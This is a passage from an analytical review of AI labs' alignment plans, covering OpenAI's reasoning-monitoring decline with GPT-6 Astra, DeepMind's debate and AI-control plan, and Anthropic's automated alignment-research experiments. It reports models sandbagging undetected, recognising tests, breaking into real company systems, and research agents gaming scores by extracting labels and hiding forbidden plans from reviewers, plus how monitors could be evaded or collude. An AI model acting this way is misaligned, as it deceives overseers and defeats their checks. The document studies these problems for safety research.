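3. Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides clear evidence of the second cause. Researchers told models to control the form or content of their reasoning, for example by thinking about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Earlier in 2026, the company had published a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a reassurance that Astra's results undercut within months.

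The evidence for the third cause is less certain. Tests by UK AISI suggested that the tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer. AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

OpenAI reported an overall "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge Astra from its reasoning. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the difference disappears when it reasons at length. Monitors that also see the model's actions catch much more, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. But when researchers told it to do badly on a test without being noticed, it succeeded, even against monitors built to catch this.

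OpenAI released the model anyway, because it considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The comparison is hard to interpret because Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But that check depends on the models writing down their suspicions, which Astra does less reliably. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, thought its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often recognised the tests.

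*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that because OpenAI's evidence that Astra is aligned comes partly from reading the model's reasoning, the company should already be less confident in that evidence, instead of warning that it might lose confidence later.

Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, but the commentary argues that the drop is too large for that explanation alone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct training on the reasoning and that changes to the model's design do not explain the results. The commentary suggests that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, which lets a model do more thinking before it writes anything, though Astra apparently uses only a little of it.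 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours accused OpenAI of "burning down the only meaningful bit of safety assurance we actually have today".

If Wiblin is right, OpenAI could repair the damage by changing how it builds models. Korbak's view would be worse news, because every developer would face the same problem as its models improve, and no company could avoid it by being careful. The public evidence does not show which of them is right.

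OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. It did not publish the limit, so nobody outside the company will know if a later model crosses it, and the verdict for now is "cannot be checked". The company is investigating whether it can reverse the loss, and is combining monitoring of models' reasoning with detectors that inspect their internal activity.

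### Pachocki's call to slow down

Pachocki went further than OpenAI's policy, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. He suggested basing those standards on policies such as the Preparedness Framework, and wanted governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce them.

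In the same essay he said that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that they are needed to defend against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, since it proposes building more powerful AI to deal with powerful AI. The argument is not strictly circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But every leading company can make the same argument about its rivals, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause.

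Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Anthropic had withdrawn this kind of commitment in February. The two-week pause gives OpenAI's commitment some credibility, but OpenAI did not say what would make withholding necessary, so the commitment is less binding than Anthropic's old thresholds were.

Kahn reported that evidence had emerged of another swarm of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

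### Outside scrutiny of the monitors

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

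A week later OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes the company's current system, from detectors inside the model to automated investigators and human responders. OpenAI had promised in August to describe the system, so the verdict on that promise is "kept".

OpenAI published its latest statement, *How we measure alignment*, on December 3, 2026. The company wrote that it "cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it" and named three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to expose misalignment that the other methods miss. Auditing is the closest of the three to the stress test in the 2023 plan.

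## Google DeepMind's technical plan, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, published its plan in April 2025, a month after OpenAI's statement of principles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains in more than a hundred pages how the company hopes to prevent severe harm, defined as harm to humanity as a whole. It covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence to later research.

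Of the seven parts of a complete plan, Google DeepMind's has a target and an unusually detailed route. It includes no deadlines and no figures for staff or compute, and Google DeepMind called it a research agenda with many problems still open.

Google DeepMind accepts that for most risks a company should release a technology in stages and fix what goes wrong, much as OpenAI proposes to do. But severe harm has to be prevented in advance, which is why physicists on the Manhattan Project had to work out whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Precautions based on little evidence can also turn out to be useless or harmful, so the plan covers only dangers that foreseeable AI could bring and defers the rest.

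### Five assumptions

| Assumption | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep relying on more compute, more data and better algorithms | Choose methods that fit into current training |
| AI will not stop at human level | People will need AI's help to supervise it |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that a company could apply at short notice |
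| AI may speed up its own development in a runaway loop | AI may have to take on more of the safety research |
| Capabilities will not leap far ahead of the compute and effort that go into them | Test the methods on each generation of models and defer more distant dangers |

Deferring any danger is reasonable only because of the last assumption. That assumption limits how much AI improves for a given increase in inputs, but not how fast the inputs grow, so several generations of models could still arrive within months. DeepMind therefore expects to notice deferred dangers in advance only if safety research speeds up as AI development does.

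Google DeepMind put off addressing goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it learns during use. It thought this unlikely soon, partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills from a few examples. It cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that its creators meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals drift, but Google DeepMind had said this skill should be monitored, and one of its reasons for waiting no longer holds.

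### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who or what is at fault:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm, for example by attacking a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it.

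The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind thinks ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions that no single developer can create.

The word "knowingly" is hard to apply. When Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems in 2026, it wrote that its targets were simulated, although separate copies of the model judged most of the same evidence to be real. DeepMind's plan would probably count this as misalignment, because it uses "know" broadly enough to include biases that training has made instinctive.

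Trying to reduce one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can use an obedient system to do terrible things. DeepMind's plan partly addresses this by aiming for models that follow the developer's intentions and refuse malicious users, but that helps only if the developer's intentions are good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance especially important for this reason. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, but leave it out of their plan.

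### Supervision by debate

The plan's first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that has the right goals. This requires a reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad, which DeepMind aims to get from scalable oversight, which it calls amplified oversight. The ideal is a judgement as good as the one a person would reach if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect on them without limit.

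The plan adds AI assistance in steps, as the task gets harder:

1. If a program can check the answer, or people can easily show the AI what to do, nobody needs amplified oversight.
2. If people can recognise a good answer more easily than produce one, RLHF is enough.
3. If people miss flaws, an AI critic points them out, as OpenAI's CriticGPT did with code.
4. If people cannot tell whether the critic is right, another AI answers the critic, the critic replies, and the exchange becomes a debate.

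Suppose an AI has written a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. In a debate, a second copy of the AI searches for flaws and points to a few lines, the first copy defends them, and a human judge decides who is right. Training rewards the winner. If the method works, the AIs find the flaw and the judge only has to assess it.

The judge follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. If every claim rested on ten others and the tree were five levels deep, the bottom level would have 100,000 claims, and the judge would examine one of them. In theory, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge whose work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is much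 larger than the class of problems whose solutions the judge could check alone.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A dishonest debater has at least two ways around that. One is to call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another, since the judge will see only one of them. Cross-examination is the remedy. The opponent asks a copy of the dishonest debater, with no memory of the debate, whether the statement is true, and the judge penalises any contradiction.

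The other trick is the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater splits a false claim into, say, 100 steps. One step is wrong, but neither side knows which, so an honest opponent who has to pick a step to attack has a 1% chance of finding the error.

DeepMind has since published a possible answer, prover-estimator debate, which *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes as progress on the problem. The opponent now gives a probability for each step instead of having to pick the flawed one. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

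Experiments have given debate much weaker support than theory has. Many of them use reading comprehension, with debaters who have read a long text and a judge who sees only the passages they quote. Shah and colleagues report that two early studies with human debaters found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. A later study found a gain with strong human debaters, but it disappeared when GPT-4 took their place. Training AI debaters against themselves raised a judge's accuracy by only about 4%. Zachary Kenton, who also worked on the plan, and his colleagues tried tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not significantly beat asking the judge, a weak model, directly.

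These experiments may understate or overstate what debate can do, because debate is designed for a gap in ability between AI systems and human judges that does not yet exist. Researchers simulate the gap by hiding information from the judge, which does not weaken the judge's reasoning, or by using a weak model as the judge, which may reason too poorly to benefit from debate. Burns and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with weak-to-strong training. DeepMind preferred debate because it was more hopeful about improving supervision than about controlling how a model generalises from flawed supervision.

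By July 2026, most of the oversight group's effort was going into experiments on debate, but Shah and Farquhar wrote that this work was still unpublished. In a related fact-checking study that was published, evidence found by an AI helped human raters a lot, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they trusted it too much and became less accurate overall. This is a concern for debate because the judge sees little except AI reasoning.

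### Rare failures and uncertain monitors

Good supervision of each answer does not cover situations that never came up in training. The best supervision also takes too many resources to apply to everything a model does, so the plan gives most of the work to AI judges that use fewer. During training, these judges help find unusual inputs on which the model behaves badly, and developers then train the model on those inputs. After release, the judges monitor the model and pass suspicious cases on for more careful review.

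Suppose a simple monitor uses 1 unit of resources per action and a careful review uses 1,000. Reviewing a million actions carefully would take a billion units. If the monitor checks them all and passes on 1% for careful review, the total is 11 million. But the actions it approves never reach careful review, so the monitor has to detect when its own judgement is unreliable. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of the plan that an unsure monitor should either reject the action or flag it. The plan therefore treats uncertainty as a separate research subject. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, check whether its answers stay the same when they reword the question, or look for signs of doubt in its activations. None of these methods is reliable yet, and a misaligned model might deliberately choose the cases that its monitor judges badly.

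Some failures are almost impossible to provoke in testing. For example, a deceptive model could misbehave only when its prompt contains the two factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Developers cannot write that prompt, but they might be able to alter the model's activations so that it behaves as if the prompt contained the factors, and then train against that behavior.

The monitor may also be misaligned and deliberately not report misbehaviour. But to hide a particular kind of misbehaviour, it would have to miss almost every case, since flagging even half of them would probably expose the problem. Developers can therefore plant small flaws in real outputs and check whether the monitor reports them. They can also paraphrase the monitored model's outputs, which makes it harder for the two models to exchange signals.

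### Protection against a misaligned model

The second line of defence, often called AI control, has to work even if the training failed. Under the plan, engineers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They run it in a sealed environment, log what it does and give it only the access its task requires. They can restrict an AI agent's access more tightly than a person's because the agent usually has a narrower job. A coding agent, for example, might be able to read the whole internet but write to only a few approved sites.

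If a monitor flags an action, the system can substitute a safer action, ask the model to try again, call in a human auditor or shut the model down. Stopping an agent is not always safe, since one that is driving a car has to be replaced by another driver. A misaligned agent also has a reason to make itself hard to replace.

In September 2026 The Indian Express reported that Gemini models had broken into the systems of three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Seventeen months earlier, the plan had recommended sealed environments and narrow access, which are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

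Control also does not ensure that a model does good research, which matters for every plan that relies on automated researchers. DeepMind expects to need AI's help with aligning successor models before superintelligence. A contained model may do no severe harm and still do this research badly, or sabotage it in ways that people find hard to detect. One generation of AI can safely help build the next only if the first line of defence succeeds, because an aligned model will do its best to align its successor.

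### Interpretability and safer designs

The plan does not rely on interpretability. The authors hoped it would eventually reveal models that only pretend to be aligned, or show whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer, but in 2025 they wrote that such uses were not yet possible. Like Leike, they advised developers to keep some interpretability tools out of training.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was working mainly on sparse autoencoders. It then tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Neel Nanda has explained that the autoencoders compared poorly with simpler tools such as linear probes. To build a probe, researchers collect examples with and without some feature, such as harmful intent, and fit a simple classifier to the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no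 labels but takes far more compute. The team has not abandoned the method completely, and later released a set of autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 3. Probes are now part of Gemini's protection against misuse.

Developers can also choose designs that are easier to supervise. DeepMind's Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) addresses cheating that takes several steps. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the final result, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depends only on whether an overseer thinks they are useful, not on what happens later. Tests that are easy to cheat usually don't look very useful, so the overseer does not have to spot the trick. However, the agent may not learn good long-term plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee.

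Another proposal is to remove speculation about dangerous AI from the training data, in case models learn to behave as the texts predict. Google DeepMind noted that this might also make a model worse at alignment research.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for misalignment.

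| Argument | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | The model may hide its abilities, and better models will outgrow the argument |
| Control | Safeguards would catch harmful actions in time | AI monitors may collude with the model |
| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal and no other | Training cannot cover every situation |
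| Understanding | The model's internal workings rule out unsafe behaviour | Far beyond current methods |

A red team tests a safety case by trying to break an assumption the case relies on. In a control test, for example, the red team makes the model as malicious as it can and checks whether the safeguards hold. The paper acknowledges that such tests are better at showing that a plan is bad than that it is good.

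Google DeepMind's researchers thought the inability argument was good enough for the models of April 2025 but might soon stop applying. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, determines when the company has to replace that argument with something stronger.

### Revisions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment. Shah and Farquhar say this made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a policy. A third version in September 2025 added harmful manipulation.

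Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took effect in April 2026. It has critical thresholds for severe harm and new, lower ones for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the lower threshold for misalignment when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its own situation that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

At that point, the inability argument has failed by definition. The 2025 plan would call for a control case, but the framework requires only periodic risk assessments. It requires a full safety case at the critical thresholds, for example when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress. Google can also accept the risk at the lower threshold if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Yet Shah and colleagues had written a year earlier that no reliable methods existed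 for assessing how misaligned a model is.

The safeguard conditions apply to public releases and high-risk internal uses but not to further development. Security requirements do apply to development, but Google may consider its security adequate if it matches the protection other companies give similar models. As in Anthropic's current policy, the standard therefore depends partly on what competitors do.

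In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed the lower thresholds because they start the work on safeguards earlier. The reviewer called the misalignment threshold arguably the most important one to get right, but found it notably vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. The framework also does not explain who can block a release or when outside experts would be involved.

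### Alignment tests on Gemini

Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro includes tests of the model's stealth and situational awareness and an analysis of how readable its reasoning is. The safety team has built two tests of whether a model will commit sabotage. One uses real situations from Gemini's deployment, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The other, Gram, automatically audits a model and then looks for the cause of anything suspicious. In a separate investigation, researchers found that a model's apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions.

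Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it thought the test measured strategic skill. Anthropic and OpenAI worry mostly that a model will behave well because it suspects it is being watched. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside tests.

Shah and Farquhar write that projects in this area are usually either important or feasible, but not both. They guess that their realistic tests would be unlikely to catch a very competent schemer.

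### What outsiders can check

Most of the plan describes research that its authors think is worthwhile, which is not a commitment they could fail to keep. A few statements are firmer.

| April 2025 | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight research will focus most heavily on debate | The team reported in July 2026 that it did; the experiments are unpublished | Kept, on the team's word |
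| The Frontier Safety Framework will put the misuse strategy into practice | Two revisions and a report on Gemini 3 Pro | Kept; the quality of Google's judgements cannot be checked |
| Safety research has to speed up in parallel with capabilities | No figures for staff or compute | Cannot be checked |

Google DeepMind has not replaced the plan. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still recommended the 2025 paper as the best account of their overall vision. They also added a separate roadmap for AI control, which they expect to rely on if models' written reasoning stops being readable. Their summary contains no figures for the team's size or compute.

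The team's priorities did change. It used to avoid the everyday problems of current Gemini models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now has a group that works on them with the product teams. Shah and Farquhar think that today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research, and they want to be ready if the next few Gemini models do that research themselves. The 2025 plan explicitly differed from OpenAI's by treating automated alignment research as a way to work faster rather than as the main aim. The new work brings the two companies closer, since Leike set out in 2023 at OpenAI to align a system that does AI research.

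In September 2026 the company opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum where its own and outside researchers could discuss AGI (Curi, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026). One of its first essays was by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who had both worked on the plan. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article, they criticised the declining transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to preserve it. They thought regulation could help and that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent.

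Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who leads its AGI safety council, told the newspaper that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He considered Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models worth thinking about, but the companies would still have to discuss how to do it. He also kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, two years before the date the plan had called plausible for powerful AI.

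## Automated alignment researchers, from goal to experiments, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's 2023 plan centered on building an AI system that does alignment research itself. In October 2025, 17 months after closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI set dates for the broader goal of automating AI research in general, with alignment as one use among several. Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that this became the company's "North Star" and that Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

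### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By "research intern" it means a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition predates the announcement, since Heaven had described the intern in much the same terms in March. But as Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI itself set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

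| What OpenAI measured | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August; less than human labour until June |
| Spending on agents | More than $600 a day for the median researcher, at the prices customers pay |
| Success | Rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty |
| Human help | People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |
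| High-level planning | Still a minimal share of what the agents write |

The first figure measures running time, although it may sound like three extra researchers for every human one, as Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Its 3.1 workdays of eight hours come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of human time, agents would be doing 76% of the work (3.1 out of 4.1), and by the arithmetic behind Leike's plan the organisation would produce about four times as much. OpenAI does not claim this, and it expects progress to grow more slowly than these measures because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it.

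The success rates are based on another AI system's judgment of whether each task had worked. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates describe only work that is fairly easy to judge. The figure on human help concerns tasks of less than a day, whereas the definition of an intern mentions tasks of a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Under Leike's plan, people would eventually have had to hand over these decisions to reach gains of 100 or 1,000 times.

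OpenAI's figures do not separate alignment research from its other research. They cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure, and an agent that repairs a training script counts the same whichever team it works for. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether automation has helped alignment research more or less than it has helped capability research, one of the main points of dispute over the 2023 plan.

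The verdict on the first goal is "kept", on OpenAI's word. The second has no verdict yet.

### Nine copies of Claude

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes Anthropic's direct test of automated alignment research, in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training, the subject of the Superalignment team's first paper. Two of the researchers, Leike and Kirchner, had belonged to that team. The researchers chose the problem partly because it already had a score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), on which a perfect result is 1.

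The teacher and student were small open models from Alibaba. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to judge which of two chat answers was better. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. None had the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. The copies reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent hour.

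Besides setting the problem and the score, the humans gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made them perform worse, because it forced them to run full experiments before using quick tests to see whether an idea was promising.

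One of their methods, which scored 0.78, shows how such a system can get past its teacher's mistakes.

1. The agents ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders, and treat its replies as a first guess.
2. They estimate how reliable the teacher is on each sort of question, for example when it is unsure or disagrees with the student.
3. They combine the guess and the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, which weighs each by its reliability, to produce a new label.
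4. They train the student on the new labels, replace the first guess with its improved answers, and repeat.

In an invented example, the student's first guess gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such questions, the chance that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the new label still favours A. If the teacher is right on 90% of them, the chance falls to about 21%, so the label favours B. OpenAI's confidence loss also let the student overrule its teacher, but applied the same rule to every question.

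Another method scored 0.93. It looked inside the student, without using labels, for a pattern that separates good answers from bad ones, and trained the student mostly on questions where this pattern and the teacher agreed. It then adjusted the student to be confident and consistent. For example, a student that gives A an 80% chance of beating B should give B a 20% chance of beating A when the answers appear in the other order.

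### How far the gain carried over

The comparison with people favors the agents, because the two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents use the test data to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of a great many attempts, and probably somewhat too high.

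As a better test, the researchers applied two of the methods to problems the agents were not optimising for, checking mathematical answers and computer code. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much weaker for code.

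Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the relabelling method that had scored 0.78. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production", which is fair for the one method tried. Nobody has reported whether the agents' best method would have done better.

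The researchers suspect they used the method badly. It starts from the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels when the researchers asked for a one-letter answer. They did not try letting the model reason first. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data available to them, so a method that does very well in the experiment can be useless elsewhere.

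The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, extracted information about the correct labels from the scoring server, or repeated runs and kept those that scored well by chance. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the setup to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

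The experiment did support one of Leike's main claims from 2023, that alignment research is easier to check than to do. The team spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than it would have needed to come up with them. But the team already knew from the scores which methods were worth reading. The researchers expect that if training rewards only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify, and they suggest also training agents to explain themselves clearly. Kirchner's earlier work at OpenAI found that such training can reduce accuracy.

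### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment was closer to the work of making a model safe to release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes on one computing chip for each method.

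The researchers tried to prevent the tricks they had seen in April. An agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A second copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

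Every behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each, the researchers calculated the share of the gap that a method closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero, so an agent cannot score well by doing well only on the easiest benchmark.

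The charts in the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show how much the best method closed for each behaviour.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
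| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
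| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### The human baseline

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

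The people could not test or revise their ideas, however, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. The score falls to zero if a single benchmark fails to improve, so one mistake that testing might have caught can leave a good idea with a score of zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, and they acknowledge that taking the highest of many noisy results makes the agents look better than they are.

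Anthropic's summary of the study was less careful. One caption compares the 85% of the deception gap that the automated researchers closed with 20% for the humans. The first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a real but much smaller lead.

The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that people may not need to supply the method for such problems, but the researchers had already chosen the failure, the benchmarks and the rules for both groups.

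### Did the fixes generalise?

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The most independent check was Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The agents had not optimised for Petri, and the researchers had not used it to select a method. The trained models beat the untrained ones on it in almost every comparison.

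The size of the improvement varied widely. Petri grades run from 1, the safest, to 10. For deception, the winning method lowered the grade from 7.5 to 5.7, which closed 28% of the gap to a grade of 1 by the study's calculation, compared with 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the grade fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closed 86% of the gap, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. The benchmark score was therefore a good guide to the audit result for prompt injection but a poor one for deception. In both cases, a method from the middle of the rankings achieved most of the improvement in the audit.

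The researchers found that good generalisation depended on using several benchmarks at once. When they scored a team on a single prompt injection test, its method closed 71% of the gap on that test and 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks and got much the same result.

The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But all ten winning methods made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it, and removed "Reliably" from the title. Anthropic's summary still describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading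 capabilities", which is too strong.

A model can also appear safer by refusing more requests. In a further run, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version got 48 on the combined measure, but the researchers rejected it because it also refused harmless requests, which they had set up a check for before the run. The best acceptable version got 22.

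The researchers excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. Most involved repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows why this tendency might not last.

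### A weaker model trains a stronger one

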